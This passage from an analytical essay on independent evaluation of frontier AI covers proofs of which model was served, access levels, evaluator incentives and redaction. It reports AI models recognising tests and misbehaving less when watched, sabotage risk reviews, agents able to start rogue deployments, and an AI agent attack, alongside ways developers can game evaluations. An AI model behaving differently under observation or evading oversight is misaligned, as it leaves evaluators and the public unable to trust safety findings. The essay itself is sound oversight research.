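The FlashProve times come from Song. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95. FlashProve and Sable measure ordinary computation differently, so their ratios are only roughly comparable. FlashProve can optionally check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. It doesn't check the random choices that most chatbots make between probable words, and it doesn't detect when the provider has cut a reply short. Sable checks for both, but each of its proofs leaks a little information, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

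A provider could prove only a random sample of its answers. With a 70- to 95-fold overhead, proving one reply in a thousand, chosen at random after the provider had answered, would add about 7 to 10 percent to its computing. If the provider had diverted a tenth of its requests to another model, 44 random demands for proof would have a 99 percent chance of exposing it. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, those 44 proofs would cost less than three dollars.

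Both systems prove what the whole-number model did, but that model sometimes picks a different next token from the original (last row of the table). If the evaluator tested the original, its result again has to be linked to a different version of the model. The developer can avoid this problem by giving the evaluator the whole-number model and selling the same one, though it would lose some accuracy. Song objects that companies don't serve such models, and that an honest provider running ordinary arithmetic will sometimes be unable to produce a proof.

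Song's own design leaves the running model unchanged and checks random parts of its calculation, allowing for rounding errors. It also keeps the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing words fixed. But at the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every reply. Reducing that allowance to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Most of the tests so far used small models. A proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

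These proofs concern individual replies, so they can't show that a company has no other model. To rule out another model, an outsider would need to account for everything the company's computers had run. A proof also can't show that the committed model is the one the evaluator tested, unless the evaluator checked its own results against the same commitment.

The same weights can behave differently in testing and in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* reproduces a case from Apollo Research in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 recognised that it was being tested and decided not to misbehave. A proof that the evaluator and the customers were served the same model would be correct, but the behaviour the evaluator saw would still have depended on the test.

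### Designing a test for a model that can be disguised

When an evaluator can't verify which version it is testing, it can change the test. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies tests in which the party being tested can secretly alter what is measured, at a cost. The evaluator can't prevent this, so it chooses a test that is still informative when it happens.

Suppose models have true safety scores from 0 to 100, and the evaluator wants to approve those with at least 60. A developer can submit a special version that scores higher than its product, but each extra point costs 1/20 of what approval is worth to the developer. If the pass mark is 60, developers whose products have true scores between 40 and 60 gain by submitting a special version. If the pass mark is 80, only those whose products have true scores between 60 and 80 gain. The evaluator then approves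 the right models, but those between 60 and 80 pass only because their developers submitted special versions, and a developer that honestly submitted a product with a score of 70 would fail.

This stops working when faking is too easy. If each faked point uses up only 1/50 of the value of approval, the pass mark would have to be 110, which is off the scale. With a pass mark of 100, every developer with a score above 50 would still gain by faking. The evaluator can do better by also approving some models below the mark by lottery, with a chance of 2 percentage points for each point above 50. A developer with a score of 55 can then expect a net gain of 10 percent of the value of approval whether it fakes a score of 100 or enters the lottery without faking. The evaluator wrongly approves about a tenth of the models between 50 and 60 instead of all of them. Developers with scores of 60 or more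 are also equally well off either way, and in the equilibrium that is best for the evaluator they raise their scores to 100 and pass.

Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the best tests for the evaluator generally combine a stricter standard with some approvals below it. A regulator could hardly defend approving models it knows to be deficient, even by lottery. The stricter standard is easier to defend, but setting it requires knowing roughly how hard it is to disguise a model. Perez-Richet and Skreta also find that a way of detecting falsification improves the best test, because the evaluator can then give less credit to results that look altered.

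Developers may be able to disguise an AI model for a test very cheaply. Meta probably spent little on tuning a version of Llama 4 to please voters compared with what it spent on training the model. If disguise cost nothing, every developer could reach any pass mark, and safe and unsafe products would be equally likely to pass. Raising the pass mark wouldn't help in that case, but spending about a dollar to compare the tested model's answers with the product's might.

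## What can be shown at each level of access?

An evaluator that can only send questions to a model may miss a flaw that it would have found by examining the model's internal calculations or reading the company's records. Access matters most when the evaluator finds nothing, because finding nothing is strong evidence against a flaw only if the search would probably have found one.

### Finding a flaw and failing to find one

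Suppose every unsafe model has a flaw, a search finds it with probability *d*, and the search never finds one in a safe model. Finding a genuine flaw then proves that the model is unsafe, even if the developer showed the evaluator only one log out of a thousand or allowed only one afternoon of testing.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. A safe model always gives a clean result, and an unsafe one does so with probability 1 − *d*, so the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is

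1 ÷ (1 − *d*).

In the release example, a clean result then has these effects:

| Chance that the search finds an existing flaw | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability of safety after it | Evaluator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.59 (refuse) | 0 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 0.75 (approve) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 (approve) | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 (approve) | 0.485 |

A search with *d* = 2/3 lets through a third of unsafe models, just like the test that is best for the developer.

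Several weak searches can add up to a strong one, but only if they miss different flaws. Four independent searches that each find a flaw with probability 0.3 would all miss it 24 percent of the time, so four clean results raise the probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.81. But suppose 30 percent of flaws always show in a model's answers and the other 70 percent never do. A hundred rounds of questions would then find no more flaws than one round, and the evaluator would need a different kind of access to find the rest.

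A demonstration proves that a model can do something, but not that it does so often. It is also conclusive only if a sound model could not have produced the same result. Suppose an alarm always goes off for a flawed model and goes off in 1 percent of runs for a sound one. An alarm on a single run multiplies the odds that the model is flawed by 100. If a critic runs the test 100 times and publishes one alarm, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.6, because 63 percent of sound models would set off at least one alarm in that many runs.

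A developer therefore needs only one good demonstration to advertise an ability, but to show that its model is safe, it needs a search that finds nothing dangerous. The developer usually has some influence over how thorough that search can be.

### From structured access to access levels

Structured access began as a way to let the public use AI. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers keep a model on their own servers and let people use it through an interface that limits what they can do. The aim was to prevent dangerous abilities from becoming widely available while still allowing safe uses. The developer also had to stop users from getting around the limits by modifying or reverse engineering the system.

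The same kind of interface can give an evaluator more access than an ordinary customer gets. According to Charnock and colleagues, Bucknall and Trager (2023) were among the researchers who proposed this use. An evaluator could study some of the model's internal workings while the weights stayed on the developer's servers.

Researchers classify access by how much of the model the evaluator can see. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. White-box access adds the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and the freedom to retrain the model towards a goal the evaluator chooses.

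Charnock and colleagues combine these with company information to define three access levels. The last column gives the kind of claim a clean result could support.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the company tells it | Claim after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question several versions of the model, read its reasoning, switch off safety filters | Brief statements about internal tests, a list of safeguards | "We found no obvious danger" |
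| AL2 | Also retrain the model on its own data and see word probabilities | Also how the company ran its tests | "We found none even when we tried to train the model to show it" |
| AL3 | Also examine and alter activations | Also full test reports, transcripts and details of the training data | "We found none in its behaviour or internals, and we checked the company's results" |

Each increase in access makes an evaluator more likely to find an existing flaw. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see word probabilities, and knows which answer to look for, can calculate that answer's probability directly. If an evaluator can retrain the model, doing so can bring out abilities that safety training has taught the model to suppress.

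Developers also have better reasons to refuse deeper access. For example, word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues nevertheless judged that the companies could clearly provide AL2. White-box methods had been the most useful for finding harmful behaviour in open models, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed model.

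An evaluator can have full access to a model and still know little about the company that uses it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore define four AI Assurance Levels for audits of whole companies:

| Level | Access | What an audit can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box, for weeks or a few months | Dangers that standard tests bring out | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
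| AAL-2 | Grey-box, staff interviews and samples of logs, for months | Cherry-picked results, carelessness | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | White-box and all company records, for years | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

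An auditor at AAL-1 takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 it checks many of them, but assumes that the parts it samples are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving it. Audits at these levels could expose a company that selects its evidence casually, but probably not one that selects it carefully. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and so could be paid to do such audits.

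Labels such as "black-box" and "grey-box" can mislead because researchers define them differently. Charnock and colleagues count access to a model's written reasoning as black-box, while the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* counts it as grey-box. Readers would learn more from a list of what the evaluator could do than from a label.

### What has changed since 2024?

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so its findings depend heavily on which techniques it uses. Questioning a model had also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a secret trigger appears. Besides white-box access, they called for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training methods, data and internal test results.

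Developers have since given evaluators some of this access, letting them read models' reasoning and test models without their usual safeguards. The technology for sharing models' internals securely is less advanced. Brundage and colleagues describe trials by Anthropic and AISI in which each side's material stayed hidden from the other, but the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

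Casper and colleagues wrote mainly about auditing a model, but evaluators now also have to consider the risks from companies' internal use of their models. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends that embedded evaluators begin with how the company monitors its AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. An evaluator with a complete copy of the weights could still be unable to answer the first two questions.

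Models have also become better at recognising tests and may behave better when they do, which is a second source of selection that the developer may not control. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers deleted the model's written speculation that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such speculation, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't catch every case of test recognition. Anthropic found internal signs of it in its Mythos Preview model 6.5 percent of the time, but the model mentioned it only 0.8 percent of the time. Suppose a search would normally find 90 percent of flaws, but an unsafe model recognises the test half the time and then behaves well. The search now finds 45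 percent, and a clean result raises the probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.65 instead of 0.91. With deeper access, an evaluator can suppress the model's internal sense of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with two models and found somewhat more of certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo Research does this kind of testing and so has an interest in getting deeper access, but the experiments do require it.

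### Does more access always help?

Extra access can't leave an evaluator that works alone worse informed, because it can always ignore what it doesn't need. The statistician David Blackwell made this precise in the early 1950s. One test is at least as informative as another if someone with only the first test's results could imitate the second by adding random noise. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when every decision-maker, whatever its prior and payoffs, does at least as well with the first test as with the second.

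By this standard, a search that finds 90 percent of flaws ranks above one that finds 30 percent, because an evaluator could imitate the weaker search by running the stronger one and discarding a random two-thirds of what it finds. White-box access ranks above black-box access for the same reason, as long as evaluators have as much time and information as they would with black-box access.

Developers often offer a trade instead, such as deeper access for a shorter time, and Blackwell's ordering may not rank the two options. Suppose an evaluator can either question a model for months or examine its internals for a week:

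| | Months of questions | A week with the internals |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 70% | 95% |
| Safe models wrongly flagged | None | 30% |
| Evaluator's payoff if approving an unsafe model is worth −3 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Evaluator's payoff if approving an unsafe model is worth −1 | 0.35 | 0.325 |

The evaluator in the release example should choose the week of access to the model's internals over the months of questioning the model. It should choose the months of questioning if it had less to lose from a mistake.

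Even when access only grows, the evaluator may gain nothing if the developer decides where it grows. Suppose an unsafe model has a flaw in one of three equally likely areas, and an evaluator always finds the flaw if it can search the right area. Compare an evaluator that chooses its own areas with one whose areas are chosen by a developer that knows where any flaw is:

| Areas open to the evaluator | Probability of safety after a clean search, if the evaluator chooses | The same, if the developer chooses |
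|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The developer of an unsafe model keeps the flawed area closed, so the evaluator learns nothing more when a second area is opened, even though its access doubles. Only opening the third area makes a difference. An evaluator that believed the two open areas were a fair sample would approve every model, for an average payoff of −1. If the developer didn't know where the flaw was, its choice of which areas to open would do no harm.

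The evaluator can treat a developer's refusal to give access like a refusal to disclose information. Brundage and colleagues recommend a version of this, in which auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and disputes go to arbitration. Financial auditing standards already provide for such an inference. As with other undisclosed information, the inference is weaker if developers of safe models also have secrets to protect.

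A developer may also adjust to the access it has granted by changing a model until the evaluator's technique finds nothing, even if the underlying fault remains. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) suggests setting aside some assessment techniques that nobody may use while improving the model.

### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access AI companies have promised outsiders will produce useful results. Access can yield little evidence when an evaluator has time to read only a small share of the records. Suppose a company opens a million logs, 100 of which record a serious problem, and an evaluator reads 1,000 chosen at random. The evaluator has less than a 10 percent chance of reading any of the 100. If the evaluator finds nothing, an initial 0.50 estimate of the probability of safety should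 rise only to about 0.52, even though the company hid nothing.

An evaluator given a company's documents may read all of its evidence and still find that there isn't much. METR had this problem in its three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In each, Anthropic argued that the risk was low, and METR judged how well the evidence supported that argument.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage their developer's work or otherwise act on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe. METR read Anthropic's unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its tests, and Anthropic's answers to a list of METR's assumptions. METR agreed that the risk was very low.

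In reply to a question from METR, Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator that could only question the model would have had little chance of discovering this.

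METR could not directly verify other answers, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It had permission to check the written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. If three in ten employees would have recognised a false answer and said so, one interview had a 30 percent chance of exposing it, and ten would have had a 97 percent chance. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

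The second review, in March 2026, covered Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but its main objections were that Anthropic had not examined closely enough whether the model recognised its tests and had offered little evidence of what the model could not do.

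In one reported test, Opus 4.6 did better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR in confidence that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less concerned about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

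The third review was the most critical. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. METR agreed with the claim but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 percent. In the release example, the evaluator refuses any model with more than a 25 percent chance of being unsafe, so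 even a unanimous "unlikely" would not have been enough to meet that limit.

Anthropic also followed up only with the five of 16 participants who had first given a more worrying answer, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But questioning only the worrying answers can only reduce their number. METR also objected to the survey's wording, because one table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

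One of the five had never answered the question directly, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as first received and one that allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Only the first includes the miscount as a fault, and METR (2026) advises readers to use that one. The choice of version matters because corrections prompted by a review also remove the evidence that they were needed. During the 2025 review, METR's list of significant issues shrank from six to three, partly because Anthropic fixed what METR had criticised. A reader who saw only the final list would have thought better of Anthropic's original argument than METR did.

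Outside review of these reports is not automatic. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review but had not done so.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion about automated research if the original report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. It had relied on similar evidence in March, after only weeks of public use. An evaluator that has to decide before release can run its own tests, but it has no evidence from public use.

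## What reaches the public when the evaluator works under the developer's contract?

An evaluator that works inside a company can publish only what its agreement with the company allows. It may therefore learn a great deal from deeper access while the public learns very little. Economists have studied this gap in certifiers, such as credit-rating agencies, which learn about a seller's goods and choose what to tell buyers.

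In this section, a reader of the evaluator's report, such as a regulator or a customer, makes the final decision. The reader's payoffs are those in the release example, and the reader approves a model only if the probability that it is safe is at least 3/4.

### What does a paid certifier reveal?

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Alessandro Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that can learn a seller's quality exactly. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will publish, and sellers then decide whether to pay.

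Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the certifier publishes everything, its fee works like Verrecchia's disclosure cost, and sellers with quality below twice the fee don't seek certification. The most profitable fee is 1/4. Half of the sellers pay it, so the certifier earns 1/8 per seller, averaged over all sellers.

The certifier earns more by publishing only a list of the sellers who paid. If buyers assume that a seller missing from the list has a quality of 0, every seller will pay up to 1/2 to be taken for average. The certifier's income is then four times as high, but buyers learn nothing about quality because every seller is on the list.

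In the release example, a certificate that revealed nothing would be worthless, because the reader refuses approval when a model has a 1/2 probability of being safe. A certifier that charged for each certificate would reveal just enough to win approval, certifying every safe model and a third of the unsafe ones, as the developer's own best test does. The reader's average payoff would be 0, even though the certifier knew exactly which models were safe.

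Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can restore full disclosure. Sellers of above-average quality lose when buyers assume they are average, so a rival certifier can attract them by offering to publish more.

METR and some other AI evaluators charge developers nothing, which removes the motive in Lizzeri's model, but they still need developers to give them access. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the hope of future access can influence an evaluation just as a job offer can. An evaluator may worry that the company won't invite it back after a harsh report.

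### Shopping for an evaluator

Ratings can mislead even if every rater is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp describe a seller of a financial asset who collects several ratings and publishes the most favourable. The seller gains little from this when the asset is simple, because its ratings hardly differ. Ratings of a complex asset vary more, and investors who don't realise that the seller picked the best one pay too much.

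Suppose three evaluators each pass every safe model and a third of unsafe ones. If they always make the same mistakes, a model with a published pass has a 0.75 probability of being safe, as before. If their mistakes are independent, a developer that consults all three can get at least one pass for 19 out of 27 unsafe models, and a model with a single published pass has only a 0.59 probability of being safe.

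More raters help buyers in Lizzeri's model, where certifiers fix their publication rules before they examine anything. They hurt buyers in Skreta and Veldkamp's model because sellers see the ratings before choosing which to publish. Developers can't select favorable evaluations in this way if they have to name their evaluators before the work begins. OpenAI has named the four evaluators in its current pilots, so readers can tell if one of them never reports.

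A developer can also choose in advance an evaluator it knows to be lenient. If readers know how lenient each evaluator is, the developer gains most from the most lenient one they still believe. If they don't know, it can choose an even more lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* objects that safety claims rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

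Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, suggests a different remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that if evaluators normally publish their evidence and methods, outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

### From pledges to contracts

The current arrangements began with promises company leaders made in September 2026, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, who would check the company's safety practices, report incidents and examine training. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise.

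Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could keep that pledge while giving evaluators far less access than an employee has.

More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions:

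- Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company embeds several evaluators with different expertise, who may say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies can redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
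- Companies can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Some signatories work for METR and Transluce, which now do this kind of work, so they have a stake in these conditions as well as experience working without them.

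In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members had company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

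A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls all four good choices. He says the pilots plausibly satisfy the accord, but not Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce also says, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

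### What do the agreements allow?

The table compares METR's pilot with four companies in early 2026 and the later embedded work. A dash marks an unconfirmed term.

| | METR's pilot with four companies | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | METR designed the process | – | Four agreed claims, under scoped rules of access | The two agree on a training run and access, and METR sets priorities within them | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
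| Who can end the work early | Any company could leave silently | – | – | – | – |
| Who can redact | Each company, its own non-public information | Anthropic, any non-public information | OpenAI can request it, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | – | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator announces | Redactions it considers highly relevant, but not exits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | – | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |
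| Who pays | No payment | No payment, but free tokens | – | No payment, by METR's policy | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| Length | Four weeks | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | – | Six weeks |

Goodfire's work is harder to compare because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. It will analyse models' internals to help monitor and debug training, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Such work may make models safer, but it isn't designed to give the public an independent assessment.

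Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The ban applies whatever Transluce finds, so readers can't infer anything about those models, good or bad, from the missing results. This gap is serious because one reason to place evaluators inside companies is to examine risks that arise before release. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will read them.

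OpenAI also has some control over who the evaluators are and over their contact with its employees. Transluce staff need its approval to take part, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees are the closest thing to an independent source on an unreleased model, but one who isn't on the list couldn't discuss a problem with Apollo in any depth without the company knowing.

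Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI could reasonably start with less access while it works out how to protect its secrets, but the pilot's findings cover only what the evaluators could see, even if OpenAI allows more access later.

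### What can readers infer from a missing company?

METR's pilot examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish this public report, but sent them a draft a week beforehand as a courtesy. Some of its earlier agreements had required a company's approval.

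METR wrote each company a private report while the company could still withdraw without the public knowing, so a company could apparently read METR's findings about it and then leave. The public report covers four companies, and it would look the same if a fifth had done this. xAI, for example, is not among the four, and a reader can't tell whether METR never invited it, it declined, or it withdrew.

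A company that can leave an assessment silently can withhold bad news, because readers can't tell whether it left or never had any evidence to hide. Suppose readers start out believing that 90 percent of companies have safe models. Half of the companies with safe models join an assessment, and so do half of those with unsafe models. The assessment is always right, and any company with a bad result leaves silently.

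Readers then put the probability that a missing company is safe at 0.82, as with the trusted developer who might have had no proof. They approve every missing company, including those that METR, in this example, would know to be unsafe. If the evaluator could announce which companies left, readers would refuse them.

Readers can infer more from a company's absence as participation becomes more common. If 95 percent of companies joined, the probability that a missing company is safe would fall to 0.31. The September pledges could therefore make absence from an assessment informative, even if the contracts still let companies leave silently. But readers would need to know which companies promised to take part in which assessment, and a general pledge to partner with evaluators wouldn't specify that.

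METR offered silent exit partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. Without the offer, some companies might not have joined, and the public would have learned nothing about them. The offer was sensible for a first attempt, but there is less reason for it once companies have publicly promised to take part.

Companies in the pilot could also have METR anonymize information about them. If a report says that one of four unnamed companies has a fault, readers would give each a 1/4 chance of being the one. The other three would benefit from proving that they don't have the fault, and the fourth company's silence would then identify it. The fourth might stay anonymous if the companies don't know which of them the report describes, or if the proof would reveal secrets.

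### What does a redaction statement add?

In a redaction statement, an evaluator publicly states whether the developer removed material and whether the conclusions depended on that material. Without the statement, readers would have to guess whether evidence was hidden. How they should interpret a redaction depends on why the developer might have made it and how far they trust the evaluator.

Suppose an evaluator reads a document that shows whether a model is safe. One such document in four contains a trade secret, and the developer always redacts those documents. If the rules also let the developer redact for any other reason, it redacts every document that shows a model is unsafe and publishes the remaining favourable ones. A redaction is then four times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one, so a redaction alone lowers the probability that the model is safe from 1/2 to 1/5.

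The evaluator, however, has seen the document and gives a verdict. The table shows the probability of safety after a favourable verdict, for evaluators who are right 90 or 99 percent of the time.

| Rule for redactions | Evaluator right 90% of the time | Evaluator right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets only | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Any reason, and the evaluator announces it | 0.69 | 0.96 |

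With the less reliable evaluator, the reader should refuse the model if the developer could redact for any reason. If the evaluator had to keep the redaction secret, a reader who didn't suspect it would put the probability at 0.90 and approve. The redaction makes little difference with the more reliable evaluator.

A limit on the reasons for redaction is as valuable as a notice that it happened. According to Apollo Research's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Someone has to decide how such a rule applies in doubtful cases, since a damning document may also contain a genuine secret. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee.

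In the pilot, METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant, so companies could remove several details that supported its main claims without triggering a notice. METR also acknowledges that it challenged relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. This disclosure let readers judge the report more accurately, but they still couldn't tell what METR had left out.

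Under a related rule in its agreement, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Suppose a company with nothing to hide refuses one request in five out of legal caution, while a company with a problem refuses four in five. A refusal then quadruples the odds that the company has a problem. Readers couldn't draw this inference if Apollo had to keep refusals secret.

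### METR's November report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is the most revealing test so far of what a redaction statement can do. It estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models now that AI does much of the research. Unlike METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, it rests on weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

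METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said this estimate may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models are.

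METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help other developers progress faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, much like the list of withheld documents that a party to a lawsuit gives the other side. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

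Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible. Evidence of what speeds up AI research may help competitors speed up theirs, which would hurt Anthropic commercially and, if faster progress is dangerous, make everyone less safe. Anthropic also says that some of its safety evidence could help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. It presents deep access for evaluators as a substitute for publishing this information, since evaluators can report conclusions that the public can't check directly.

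Cotra argues for publishing more. AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, so they need detailed public evidence before they can copy good safety practices or agree on standards. Scientists outside the companies need it too, and they have less to gain from fast progress than company employees do. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Anthropic's objection is strongest when the evidence would help competitors build more capable models as well as safer ones, as evidence about faster research might.

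### Who can rely on the report?

METR and Anthropic both saw the redacted evidence, but METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations remain very uncertain. Because the evidence is ambiguous, readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. They could have checked that judgment themselves if Anthropic had published the evidence.

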